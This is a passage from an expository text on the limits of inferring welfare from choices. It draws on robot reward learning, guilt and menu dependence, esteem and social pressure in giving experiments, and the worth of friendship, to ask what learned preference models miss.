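These results depend on the right explanation being among those the learner considers, and often it isn't. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Dragan, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. If the robot's model of her preferences doesn't include distance from people, it has to attribute the push to something the model does include, such as the height at which it carries a cup. It then changes how high it carries cups, even though she didn't ask for that.

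Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that a robot that assigns a probability to every goal on its list still treats each push as evidence about which of those goals is right, even when none is. In Dragan's remedy, the robot estimates how relevant each correction is to the goals it knows and learns little from corrections that seem irrelevant. In a user study with a robot arm, this reduced the unintended learning.

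The same caution would help with the brother's café. A learner with walking time as its only feature assigned each extra minute a value of plus 0.14. If its data also included the woman's other errands, in which she always went to the nearest shop, no single value per minute would explain both those errands and her choice of café. That would be reason to suspect that something is missing, but not enough to identify what.

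Researchers have tried asking people for the feature missing from a robot's reward function. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and Tomlin (2020) had people guide a robot from situations where the missing feature was strong to situations where it was absent. The robot learned the feature from these movements and added it to its reward function, which then generalized better than one learned from ordinary demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that identifies which features a person's teaching has left undetermined and directs her attention to them when it asks for her preferences. This robot starts with a list of candidate features, so somebody must already have thought of the right one. Bobu and Tomlin's method doesn't need such a list, but the person has to be able to show the robot more and less of the feature. She can easily do this for distance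 from a laptop, but it is harder to see how she would do it for guilt.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's judgments but doesn't reach the reward model. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines judgments across hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others, regardless of how much is at stake each time.

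Suppose the brother works only two days in five. On those days coffee at his café is worth 10 points to his sister, and on other days it is worth 1. Coffee at the nearer café is always worth 2. She goes to her brother's café on only 40 percent of days, so a learner with no data on his work schedule ranks the nearer café higher, even though seeing her brother is her strongest motive. If the learner had to send her to the same café every day, her brother's would be the better choice, averaging 4.6 points a day against 2.

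*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautiously concludes from results like these that developers can get useful behaviour from a learned reward, but that this doesn't justify treating the reward as a measure of how well off people are. Welfare economists have found that choice data alone can't provide such a measure, even if the person makes no mistakes and the observer can see everything about every option.

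### When the menu affects how people feel

The proof turns on menu dependence, meaning that the value of an option changes with the other options available. Let *X* be a menu and *x* an option on it, and let $U(X,x)$ be how well off a person is when she takes *x* from *X*. If she always takes the best option, which we can call $x^*$, then for every other *x* on the menu

$$U(X,x^*) \ge U(X,x)$$

Now add any function $W(X)$ that depends on the menu but not on what she takes from it. Both sides go up by the same amount:

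$$U(X,x^*) + W(X) \ge U(X,x) + W(X)$$

The inequality still holds, so she makes the same choice from every menu. But *W* can make her much better off with one menu than with another, and her choices don't reveal this. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, state as a theorem that, whatever choices an observer records, any one of the menus could be the one that makes the person happiest. They call the theorem trivial once stated.

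Allowing for noise does not change this. In the formula for noisy choice, $W(X)$ is in the score of every option on the menu, so it cancels, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did in the derivation of direct preference optimization. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the menu, so raters who only compare answers to the same prompt provide no evidence about how a good answer to one prompt compares with a good answer to another.

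Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, illustrate the argument with Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. Suppose there are 10 dollars, and each dollar she gets is worth 1 point to her. Norma cares only about her own money, but she feels guilty if she takes all 10 dollars when she could have shared them. That guilt would take away 8 points, leaving her with 2, so she splits the money evenly and gets 5. If somebody else gave her the 10 dollars, she would feel no guilt and would get all 10 points.

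Clara, by contrast, feels no guilt but dislikes unequal outcomes however they come about. Having all 10 dollars while her friend has none is worth 2 points to her.

| | Norma | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the money equally | 5 | 5 |
| Takes all 10 dollars | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 |
| Somebody else splits the money equally | 5 | 5 |
| Somebody else gives her all 10 dollars | 10 | 2 |

Both women split the money, and a utility function fitted to Norma's choices would fit Clara's equally well. The difference between them is a *W* of 8 points on the menu where "all 10 dollars" is the only option. A system that divides money for them as they would have divided it themselves gives Clara what she wants but leaves Norma 5 points worse off.

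Kőszegi and Rabin give a formula in which behaviour and well-being come apart completely:

$$h = f(s,o) - \theta\,\big[\,g_{\max} - g(s,o)\,\big]$$

Here *s* and *o* are the person's own payoff and the other person's, *f* is what she enjoys, *g* is what she feels she ought to bring about, $g_{\max}$ is the highest value of *g* she could have reached, and $\theta$ is how much it hurts to fall short. Norma fits the formula if *f* is her own money, *g* is min(*s*, *o*) and $\theta$ is 1.6. If she takes everything, *g* is 5 below $g_{\max}$, so she loses 8 points. With a large enough $\theta$, *g* alone determines what she does, and she would make the same choices as the 25 subjects in Andreoni and Miller's experiment who equalized payoffs at every price. Perhaps all 25 valued equality, but their choices would look the same if they had all been wishing that somebody would give them all the money.

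Choices can hide envy in the same way. Most people in experiments would rather have 11 dollars while a stranger gets 25 than have 10 dollars each. This suggests that they don't much mind having less than the stranger, though some may be happier with 10 each and unable to bring themselves to take 15 dollars away from the stranger. Kőszegi and Rabin point to a survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues, in which people reported less satisfaction with a settlement when the other side got more and their own share stayed the same. Economists had tended to trust choices over survey answers, but the answers could be better evidence if people feel envy and refuse to act on it.

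### Asking people whether they want to choose

An experimenter could respond by offering Norma a meta-choice, which is a choice about which choice to face. For example, the experimenter could ask whether she would like to hand the decision to somebody who is certain to give her everything. If she accepted, she would get 10 dollars but also 8 points' worth of guilt, because she could have shared the money and would be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. She declines, splits the money and gets 5 points. Clara also declines, because having everything is worth only 2 points to her. An observer would conclude that both women are better off deciding for themselves.

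Asking Norma whether she wants to be asked wouldn't help either. As long as she could bring about an equal split, she feels responsible for not doing so. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that if a person's well-being depends only on which final outcomes she could have brought about and which one she did, no procedure made up of choices can give her the outcome without also giving her the responsibility.

Guilt might fade as the decision gets farther from the outcome. Suppose Norma loses only 3 points to guilt when she hands over the decision. She would then get 7 points, which is more than 5, and we would correctly infer from her meta-choice that she'd like to be given everything. But Dora might make the same choice for another reason. Having everything is worth only 2 points to her, but she gets 5 points of relief from leaving a decision to somebody else. If a planner gave each of them all the money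 without asking, Norma would gain and Dora would lose.

Bernheim and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that a person values the outcome itself and also gets a good or bad feeling from each stage of choosing. Whatever values an observer assigns to the outcomes, some set of feelings would lead to exactly the same choices at every stage. The observer could recover the true values by assuming that the topmost stage produces no feelings, but the choices made there can't test that assumption. Adding a stage above it would only require another assumption about the new stage.

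Researchers still infer how people feel from what they choose. If someone is indifferent between receiving 2 dollars and doing a task that pays 3, they value the task's unpleasantness to her at 1 dollar. Field studies use similar reasoning when they put a monetary value on social pressure based on how far people go to avoid a fundraiser. So does a well-known model of temptation by Gul and Pesendorfer, in which a person who keeps candy and apples in the house can't be better off with only apples. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that she might be happier without the candy but never throw it out, because doing so would make her feel like a weakling.

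### Measuring the feelings

Bernheim and colleagues address this problem by collecting data on feelings as well as choices. They recruited 2,800 people online in 2021 and had them divide small sums with a randomly assigned partner. In seven dictator games, participants chose between a more equal and a less equal allocation, such as 2 dollars each or 4 dollars for the participant and nothing for the partner. In another part of the experiment, a computer picked the allocations, and the partner learned that the participant was not responsible. About half of the participants also played opt-out games, in which they could take 3 to 5 dollars and leave without the partner ever knowing that there had been anything to share.

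After each decision, participants rated how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction each option gave them or would have given them, from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted the noisy-choice formula to the dictator games, using these seven ratings as the features of each option. Moving an option's guilt rating from the bottom of the scale to the top made participants 13 percentage points less likely to choose it. The same change made them 28 points more likely to choose it for financial satisfaction, 31 for happiness and 39 for overall satisfaction.

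The resulting weights give a value for any set of feelings, including those people have when a computer decides. The researchers converted these values into dollars by comparing them with money that the computer gave to the participant while the partner got nothing, so $4 from the computer is worth $4 by definition. Taking the $4 oneself, when the alternative was $2 each, was worth only $2.31 to the average participant. Choosing $2 each was worth $4.34.

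Participants were better off with the same allocation when the computer picked it than when they chose it themselves, by an average of $1.03 for the less equal allocations and $0.37 for the more equal ones. Choosing therefore made both options worse for participants, but it affected the selfish option more, so sharing looked better than it would have to somebody with no responsibility. When the researchers compared both options for every participant, the advantage of the more equal allocation was 80 cents larger if participants chose than if the computer did. A planner who relied on people's choices would overstate the chooser's net benefit from more equal outcomes by that amount, and would overstate the share of people who are better off with those outcomes by between 7 and a little over 15 percent, depending on the game.

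The average participant still differed from Norma. She got $4.34 from an equal split that she chose herself, and people generally valued the more equal allocations more highly when the computer picked them. If the computer did the picking, she would therefore probably value an equal split more than $4. Her choices exaggerated how much she cared about equality, but they correctly showed that she preferred the equal split.

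In a version of the experiment where participants could see which allocation the computer had turned down, the benefit of not having to choose fell to 17 cents for the more equal allocations, which was not distinguishable from zero. It was still 76 cents for the less equal ones.

The opt-out games provided a test of meta-choices. Here is what it was worth to play each dictator game, first as a researcher would infer it from the payments people took to leave, and then according to the feelings they reported when they had to play:

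| Options in the dictator game (self, partner) | Value inferred from opting out | Value from reported feelings |
|---|---|---|
| $2 and $1.50, or $4 and $0 | $3.82 | $3.88 |
| $2 and $2, or $4 and $0 | $4.11 | $5.01 |
| $2 and $2, or $3.50 and $0 | $3.87 | $4.77 |

In two of the three games, people's opt-out choices made the chance to share look about 90 cents less valuable than it was. Two effects biased these choices in opposite directions. People felt worse about leaving with a payment than about getting the same money from the computer, which made them reluctant to leave. But having the option to leave also made staying worth between 40 cents and a dollar less to them, which made them more willing to leave. Meta-choices like these would measure value correctly only if the two effects happened to cancel out.

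### What the remedy assumes

Combining survey ratings with choices addresses a weakness of surveys that ask only how happy people are. Suppose a man rates his hunger at 3 and his tiredness at 6, where higher is better. If he then rates his happiness at 4 and his satisfaction at 5, he has given hunger twice the weight of tiredness in the first answer and half the weight in the second. His choices between food and sleep may be the only evidence of which weights are right. In the experiment, guilt and financial satisfaction helped to predict choices even after the researchers had accounted for happiness and overall satisfaction, so neither happiness nor overall satisfaction fully measured what people wanted.

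The researchers' model, with weights fitted to the opt-out games, accurately predicted choices in the dictator games. Participants who rated their feelings before choosing gave much the same ratings as those who did so afterwards, which makes it less likely that people had adjusted their feelings to justify their choices.

All of these tests use situations in which people chose. Nobody chose when the computer picked the allocation, so no test can show that a given amount of guilt or pride has the same weight there. Bernheim and colleagues instead rely on a philosophical premise that people ultimately want only to have certain states of mind. If that is true, a menu can matter only by changing how a person feels, and her ratings already include the change. Sen's commitment doesn't fit this premise, because a committed person may act without expecting to feel any better for it. A man's desire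 for his wife to be faithful, rather than just to feel sure that she is, doesn't fit it either.

Bernheim warned in 2016 that people have to decide for themselves what the numbers on rating scales mean, and may decide differently when their circumstances change. Patients with colostomies report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse the operation. He suspected that they had come to treat their condition as normal and so marked the middle of the scale. If "very guilty" meant something different to participants when they had made the decision than when a computer had, part of the $1.03 would reflect how they used the scale. The hybrid method can handle misreported feelings only if people misreport them in the same way in both situations.

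Still, the method can distinguish Norma from Clara, which is impossible from their choices alone. Its assumptions are also explicit, whereas an economist who infers welfare directly from choices usually doesn't mention the assumption that *W* is zero.

Kőszegi and Rabin think economists usually don't need to worry about this. Their most extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death, but would be happiest if death were the only option. Her choices are the same as everyone else's, but common sense is enough to rule her out. They consider revealed preference too powerful a tool to give up, and think its assumptions are often so mild that we should doubt them only for specific reasons. We have no such reasons when people choose between coffee and tea, but we do when they share money, because they plainly feel guilty or proud about it.

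Bernheim and colleagues also found grounds for doubt in larger decisions, through three surveys of about 500 people each in 2025. Most respondents said they would get better results if they spent more time planning their finances, health or careers. When asked what stopped them, 45 to 49 percent of these respondents gave reasons such as anxiety, complexity or feeling overwhelmed. In another survey, the researchers asked about raising the penalty for early withdrawals from retirement savings from 10 percent to 30 percent, to help people control themselves. Forty-four percent of respondents said this would make them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19.3 percent said so if the government imposed it. People preferred to make this choice themselves, unlike in the experiment. At least 56 percent of those who expected to benefit from choosing the higher penalty did not expect to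 benefit if someone else chose it for them.

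## Social esteem and the wish to be thought well of

Norma felt guilty about taking all the money whether or not anyone else would find out. People who want esteem, by contrast, care what others will think of them, so they can value an act highly when others are present and not at all when they are alone.

Suppose four people each put 5 dollars in a collection box for a children's hospital. Amir, an altruist, wants the hospital to have the money and would be just as pleased if somebody else gave it. Bea enjoys the act of giving (economists call this warm glow), so somebody else's 5 dollars would be no substitute for her own. Hugo would lose some self-respect if he walked past the box without giving, but he would happily take another route to avoid seeing it. Elena wants her colleagues to think she is generous, and she would keep her money if they wrongly believed she had already given. The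 four gifts are identical, so a learner with data only on the contents of the box could not distinguish these motives.

### How esteem enters a utility function

Economists usually represent esteem by adding a term for what observers infer about a person from her act. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, use this form:

$$U = u(a;\theta) + y + \nu\, S\big(E[\theta \mid a] - \rho\,\bar\theta\big)$$

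Here *a* is how much of some admirable thing she does, $\theta$ is how much she cares about it for its own sake, and *y* is her income. $E[\theta \mid a]$ is observers' best guess at $\theta$ after seeing *a*. They compare this guess with a standard, $\rho$ times the average person's $\bar\theta$. The function *S* turns the difference into pride if positive and shame if negative, and $\nu$ measures how visible the act is. In a simpler version, people care how the act itself compares with what others do, so the last term is $\nu S(a - \rho\bar a)$.

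Elena's case shows how the inference works. Suppose her colleagues classify people as generous or ungenerous, and their opinion is worth 8 dollars to her times the probability they assign to her being generous. Giving 5 dollars brings her 2 dollars' worth of satisfaction, so without any esteem she would lose 3 dollars. Half the people in the office are generous. Her colleagues expect all the generous people and a quarter of the others to give, so they think that 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80 percent, of givers are generous, and that no non-givers are. Giving in front of them therefore earns her 6.40 dollars' worth of esteem.

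Then a newspaper reports that the hospital wastes donations. Elena knows the report is false, but her colleagues believe it and now expect only half of the generous people to give. By the same arithmetic, they think 67 percent of givers and 40 percent of non-givers are generous. Giving now improves her standing by only 27 percentage points, which is worth 2.13 dollars.

| | Gift itself, less its cost | Esteem from giving | Total | Chance that she gives |
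|---|---|---|---|---|
| In private | −3 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| In front of colleagues | −3 | 6.40 | 3.40 | 97% |
| In front of colleagues, after the report | −3 | 2.13 | −0.87 | 30% |

The last column uses the noisy-choice formula, with a dollar counting as one point of score. A learner that had seen only the public gifts would fit a score difference of 3.40 and predict that Elena gives 97 percent of the time in private too. Adding a feature for whether anybody is watching would correct that prediction. The feature wouldn't help after the newspaper report, when the gift, the audience and Elena's own view of the hospital are all unchanged.

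A utility function can express a wish for esteem, but only if the description of each option includes what observers will conclude from it. To predict that, the learner has to model observers' beliefs, which depend on why people give. If Elena's colleagues realized how many gifts were for show, each gift would impress them less, and some people would stop giving. The learner therefore has to find behaviour and beliefs that are consistent with each other.

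### Avoiding knowledge of harm

An influential experiment suggests that much apparent concern for fairness is concern about appearances. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had dictators choose between A, which paid 6 dollars to the dictator and 1 to another participant, and B, which paid 5 dollars to each. Seventy-four percent chose B. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a dictator prefers B if she dislikes each dollar of her lead more than she dislikes losing 20 cents.

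In another version of the game, A still paid the dictator 6 dollars and B paid 5, but she didn't know what the other person would get. A coin flip had settled whether the other person got 1 dollar from A and 5 from B, as before, or the other way round, in which case A was better for both of them. She could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Anybody who prefers B in the original game should click, because she can then take B if A would hurt the other person and A if it wouldn't. Suppose her utility falls by 0.4 for each dollar she gets above what the other person gets. Her average utility is 5.3 if she clicks and chooses accordingly, but 4.8 if she takes A without looking.

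Yet 44 percent of dictators didn't click. When A did hurt the other person, everyone who hadn't looked chose A, while three quarters of those who had looked chose B. Overall, 37 percent chose B, half the share that had chosen it when the payments were in plain view. A third version had two dictators, and the unfair outcome occurred only if both chose it. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post about the experiment, reports that each dictator was much more likely to choose selfishly in this version.

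Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others". Those are different motives, since one concerns self-respect and the other concerns the esteem of other people. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ran a version that helps to separate them. Their dictators took the money from envelopes in private, so neither the experimenters nor the recipients could know who had done what. They also had to open one of two folders whether or not they wanted the information, so staying ignorant no longer took less effort. Fifty-three percent chose not to know, and the share choosing B fell from 78 to 22 percent. With only 27 dictators these figures are rough, but they suggest that people want to avoid looking bad in their own eyes, since nobody else could identify them.

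This avoidance is well established. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, pooled 14 studies of this game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 percent, chose without looking. The rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent across studies, and it fell sharply in one experiment when participants saw the payments unless they asked not to. Some participants may not click because they aren't paying attention, but inattention doesn't explain why participants readily click when ignorance can't excuse a selfish choice.

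For preference learning, this means that the description of each option has to include what the person knows about its consequences. A learner trained on the first version of the game would have inferred that three quarters of dictators would give up a dollar so that somebody else could have four more. It would then have predicted that they'd check how their choice would affect the other person before making it, but many of them didn't.

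### Fundraisers at the door

Dictators who avoid information give researchers a hint about their motives. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, looked for a similar hint in whether people avoid being asked for money. Leaving out gifts by mail, their model gives a householder with wealth *W* who donates *g* at the door a utility of

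$$U = u(W - g) + a\,w(g) - s(g)$$

The first term is what she gets from the money she keeps, and the second is what she gets from giving. The third, *s*, is social pressure, the discomfort of refusing someone in person. It is highest if she gives nothing and falls steadily to zero as her gift rises to a respectable sum. She avoids it if she doesn't open the door.

Between April and October 2008, solicitors visited 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. They collected for either a well-known local children's hospital or an out-of-state hazard research centre that few residents had heard of. Some households got no warning. A second group found a flyer on their doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and a third group got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed. A warning should bring more people to the door if they mostly enjoy giving,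 and fewer if they mostly give under pressure.

Without a flyer, 41 percent of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by 9 percent, and the flyer with a box reduced it by 23 percent, counting the 12 percent of households that ticked the box. The plain flyer had no effect on how many gave, perhaps because it attracted willing donors and drove away reluctant ones in about equal numbers. The flyer with a box reduced the number of givers by 28 percent for the hospital and 40 percent for the research centre. Almost all of the lost gifts were 10 dollars or less.

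People might avoid a solicitor for other reasons. If the flyer made the charity seem less reputable, large gifts should have fallen too, and they didn't. If people wanted to give and merely disliked talking to solicitors, they could have sent the money by mail or online, but only one household did. People might also stay away to protect their reputation, if not answering the door looks better than refusing. DellaVigna and colleagues think this explanation fits less well, because a household that ticks the box shows the solicitor, and possibly the neighbours, that it is avoiding the request.

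To measure the pressure in dollars, the researchers needed to know how much money would get people to come to the door. Surveyors visited 11,900 other households and offered 0, 5 or 10 dollars for a short survey, with and without flyers. Combining the two experiments, the researchers estimated that the discomfort of refusing the solicitor was equivalent to losing 3.75 dollars if the charity was the hospital and 1.44 dollars if it was the research centre.

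Suppose Rosa values each dollar the hospital receives at 70 cents, and refusing to give would cause her 3.75 dollars' worth of discomfort. Each dollar she gives relieves 37.5 cents' worth of that discomfort, until a gift of 10 dollars ends it. Each dollar up to that point therefore brings her 1.075 dollars' worth of benefit, so she gives 10 dollars. She ends up 3 dollars worse off than if she had been out, but refusing would have left her 3.75 dollars worse off. A model trained only on the receipts would infer that the hospital receiving 10 dollars is worth at least 10 dollars to Rosa, when it is worth 7.

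About half of the donors, like Rosa, would have preferred to avoid the solicitor. On average, a visit for the hospital left each household $1.10 worse off and raised 24 cents after costs. These estimates assume that avoidance accurately measures discomfort, but people's choices about whether to face a decision can be a poor measure of how making it feels.

The experiment distinguishes gifts people are glad to make from gifts they would rather have avoided. It doesn't separate esteem from altruism, because the term $a\,w(g)$ covers the prestige of giving as well as warm glow and concern for patients. A woman who came to the door hoping the solicitor would admire her therefore counts as a willing giver.

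### The price of being seen

Butera and colleagues measured the value of esteem more directly, by asking people what they would pay for others to know how they had behaved, or to stop them from finding out. In June 2017, two YMCA branches in North Carolina invited their 15,382 members to join a month-long programme in which an anonymous donor would give the YMCA 2 dollars for each day a participant came to exercise. Some participants would also get public recognition through an email to everyone in the recognition group, listing each person's name, attendance and money raised.

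Before the month began, each participant considered 11 possible levels of attendance, from no visits to 23 or more. For each level, she said whether she would want to be in the recognition group and how much of an 8-dollar reward she would give up to get her choice. For a tenth of participants, a computer could use the answer that matched their actual attendance. It drew a random price, and a participant who had offered more than that price got her choice and paid the price, not her offer. Overstating her offer could therefore make her pay more than the choice was worth to her, and understating it could make her miss out at a price she would have been happy to pay. The computer assigned everyone else at random, so people could infer little about a participant from her absence from the email.

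The design improves on watching who avoids a solicitor because it shows how the value of recognition rises with performance and doesn't require participants to predict correctly how often they will exercise. Recognition raised attendance by 17 percent, and 93 percent of participants were willing to pay to appear in the email or to stay out of it for at least one level of attendance. On average, the quarter who attended most placed a positive monetary value on being listed, while the quarter who attended least placed a negative value on it.

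The researchers then ran a similar experiment online, in which participants raised money for the Red Cross by repeatedly pressing two keys. In one round their scores were private, in another they were private but also earned them money, and in a third a web page would show their photographs, scores and ranks to the other participants. Public recognition raised scores by 13 or 14 percent in each of three groups: strangers on the online platform Prolific, students from a pool at Berkeley who might know one another, and business students in the same statistics class at Boston University.

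The groups responded alike, but they felt very differently about being seen. The table below follows from the average curves that Butera and colleagues fitted to participants' offers:

| | Average score in private | Score above which recognition is welcome | Value of recognition at the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers online | 808 | about 540 | +$0.28 |
| Berkeley pool | 990 | about 980 | +$0.03 |
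| Boston classmates | 816 | about 1,480 | −$2.40 |

Most of the strangers could expect a little pride just from doing the task, but the classmates would have had to do far better than average before they wanted anyone to know how they did. In total, recognition did more good than harm among the strangers, about equal good and harm in the Berkeley pool, and more harm than good among the classmates and the YMCA members. A learner that had only the scores would have missed this difference, because recognition affected scores nearly equally in all three online groups.

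The researchers checked these prices by using them to predict how much harder people would work for pay. If recognition makes people work harder because it is worth money to them, its price and its effect on effort together imply the effect of pay. In the online experiments, the predictions were slightly higher than the real effects of pay, but the difference could have been due to chance. The YMCA predictions were similarly close to members' own forecasts of how they would respond to pay.

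In *Replication Report* (2023), Tilman Fries reran the analysis of the three online experiments with the original data and code. He reproduced the results and found two small coding errors, neither of which changed a conclusion. One hid an effect of round order on scores in two of the groups. The other made the strangers' curve look less bent than it was. The bend means that people dislike doing badly more than they like doing equally well. Fries also fitted a separate curve to each participant and found large differences within every group, so an average curve can be a poor guide to how a particular person feels about being seen.

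The prices still don't fully identify the motive, because every visit to the YMCA also raised money for it. Members who paid to appear in the email may have wanted to look fit, charitable or both.

### Inferring a wish for reputation from one choice

Experimenters can ask for 11 prices, but observers often have to judge somebody's motives from a single act. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) modeled how observers do this in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*. They used Split or Steal, the final round of the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two players secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never pays less than splitting, yet players on the show split about half the time.

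The model starts with a player who has no audience. It weighs the money she might win, any lead she would have over the other player and any shortfall:

$$\omega_M f(\text{money} - m_0) \;-\; \omega_A f(\text{lead}) \;-\; \omega_D f(\text{shortfall})$$

The function *f* is roughly a logarithm, so each extra dollar counts for less, and $m_0$ is what she had expected to win. The second and third terms are the Fehr-Schmidt motives, a dislike of being ahead and a dislike of being behind. The model averages the whole expression over what the other player might do, according to her belief about how likely he is to split. It then adds three terms for the studio audience and the viewers at home:

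$$-\,\kappa_M f(\hat\omega_M \cdot \text{pot}) \;+\; \kappa_A f(\hat\omega_A \cdot \text{pot}) \;+\; \kappa_D f(\hat\omega_D \cdot \text{pot})$$

Each $\hat\omega$ is the weight an audience would infer from her choice, and each $\kappa$ is how much she cares about that inference. She wants people to think that she isn't greedy, doesn't take advantage of others and doesn't let others take advantage of her. Her utility, like Elena's, contains a model of her observers. The noisy-choice formula turns the totals into a probability of splitting.

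The model infers her motives by running this calculation in reverse. It starts with a range of plausible weights and beliefs, then gives more probability to those that made her choice more likely. If she splits, the model infers that she probably cares less about money and more about not ending up with more than the other player, wants people to think her fair, and expected the other player to split too. If she steals, it infers that she cares more about not looking like a pushover. People recruited online drew much the same conclusions from the same choices.

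The model estimates six weights and a belief from one choice between two options, which is possible only because it starts with assumptions about how common each motive is. Suppose it starts with fairness and reputation as equally likely motives for a player, and either motive would lead her to split 80 percent of the time. After she splits, the model would still rate the two as equally likely. If it had started with fairness three times as likely, that ratio would also stay the same. Houlihan and colleagues fitted the starting assumptions to what people believe about players, so when a choice can't distinguish two motives, the model's estimate of their relative likelihood comes from those beliefs.

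The researchers then tested whether the inferred motives help predict the emotions people expect a player to feel when she learns the result. The model learned from 554 people's ratings of 20 emotions, including guilt, envy, pride and embarrassment. They compared its predictions with the ratings of 1,512 other people, who also saw a photograph and short description of each player. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full model scored 0.854. A version that ignored what a player's choice reveals about her motives scored 0.762, and a version in which players care only about money scored 0.663. The money-only model did especially badly on guilt, envy, gratitude and respect. But it left out the fairness terms as well as the reputation terms, so the comparison doesn't show how much reputation contributes by itself.

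The scores measure agreement with observers. Houlihan and colleagues write that they did not test whether the observers or the model were right about the players. They couldn't have done so with these data, because they made up the games by combining photographs, pots of money and choices, so no player's real motives or feelings were available for comparison. The model is therefore weak evidence that a learner can discover why somebody split the pot, but better evidence that it can predict what an audience will think of her for splitting it. Elena's learner was missing this part of the signalling formula, where the audience's opinion matters even if it is wrong.

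### Whether a system should help people look good

Suppose a system has learned how much Elena wants esteem and can predict what her colleagues will think. If it uses this knowledge to help her look better, people whose choices it has never seen may look worse. Whether it should help her depends partly on how that affects them.

If four YMCA members visit 2, 4, 4 and 6 times a month, and people judge each of them against the average of 4, their standings are −2, 0, 0 and +2. If an assistant then persuades one of the members with 4 visits to come 8 times, the average rises to 5 and the standings become −3, −1, +3 and +1. That member gains 3 points and the others each lose 1, although they exercise as much as before. If esteem is proportional to standing, one person's gain always equals the others' combined loss. If shame hurts more than pride pleases, the group can end up worse off.

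The prices that participants put on recognition don't include the loss to the people they outshine. If a member pays 5 dollars to appear in the email, her choice shows what appearing is worth to her, but not how it affects the others. Announcing only the best performers doesn't solve the problem, because everyone can still work out who isn't among them.

There is still a case for satisfying the wish to be thought well of, since recognition got YMCA members to exercise more and raised money for the Red Cross at little financial cost. Butera and colleagues describe a long dispute among legal and political theorists over policies that work partly through shame. Amitai Etzioni and others favour these policies as a way to get people to adopt their community's norms, while Martha Nussbaum and others consider them an offence to human dignity.

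How the assistant improves her standing also matters. If it gets her to the gym more often, she is healthier and the YMCA has more money, which may justify some embarrassment for the others. It could also gain her the same 3 points by mentioning to her friends how rarely they go, but that would make nobody healthier. A utility function fitted to her choices could value both methods equally, since it measures only what she gets. A chatbot could flatter her without comparing her to anyone, but its praise wouldn't mean that anybody thought well of her.

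Drawing on their fundraising experiment, DellaVigna and colleagues argue that charities should warn people before a visit and let them opt out. This would spare reluctant donors and might raise more money, because generous people who know about a visit are more likely to be at home. An assistant that organized Elena's office collection could do the same by telling everyone when the box was coming round and letting them give in private. Elena could still give in front of her colleagues, but they would no longer have to give 5 dollars to avoid looking mean beside her.

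## Relationships with particular people

If all of Elena's colleagues left the company, the good opinion of their replacements would suit her just as well, but friendship depends on the particular person. Suppose Nadia is moving house, and her friend Tom spends his Saturday carrying her boxes. Besides the moved boxes, she gets what economists and philosophers would call a relational good. She can't have it alone, and nobody can stand in for Tom, even someone just as cheerful and better at lifting furniture. Its worth also depends on why Tom came. If Nadia found out that her mother had paid him 100 dollars, his help would mean less to her, even though the boxes had still been moved. Sacks makes this point about friends and family in *Moral Reciprocity*, writing that they were there "when you needed them, not when you could pay for them".

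A learner can allow for Nadia's need for company by including other people in its option descriptions. It is harder to represent Tom as irreplaceable. A reward model scores options by their features, so if Tom's features are "friend, 34, funny, owns a van", the same option with anyone else who fits that description gets the same score. A designer could add a feature that just means "is Tom", but learning its value would not help to predict how Nadia feels about anyone else, and she may have made only a few dozen choices that involve him. Tom's reason for coming is even harder to capture, because it is not in the record of Nadia's choices, and Tom's own choices may fit several reasons.

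### Refusing to name a price

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that friendship and money can't be compared, and that believing this is part of being a friend. If he was right, no utility function can express what friendship is worth, whatever features it includes, because a function that gives both options a number has to rank one above the other or make them equal.

Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, sets out Raz's argument about trading friendship for money and tries to refute it. In her example, an eccentric billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Most people would refuse such an offer and be indignant that anyone thought they might accept. Raz held that social convention makes this response part of friendship, and that it expresses a high regard for the friend. He argued that it must therefore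 rest on some belief about how the friendship compares with the money. Believing that the friendship is worth less, or the same, would not express high regard. Believing that it is worth more would explain why people won't sell a friend, but then they should be happy to buy one. Since people won't do that either, Raz concluded that they must believe the two are incomparable. In his view, people who rank money above friends are "simply incapable of having friends", rather than mistaken.

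People often leave their friends behind for better-paid jobs in other cities, and nobody is indignant. Raz anticipated the objection that this amounts to trading friendship for money. He thought that taking cash to drop a friend treats the friendship as something for sale, whereas moving away for work treats it as one part of a life that has other parts. Similarly, most people would refuse a lump sum to be exposed to a carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for a job that exposes them to one.

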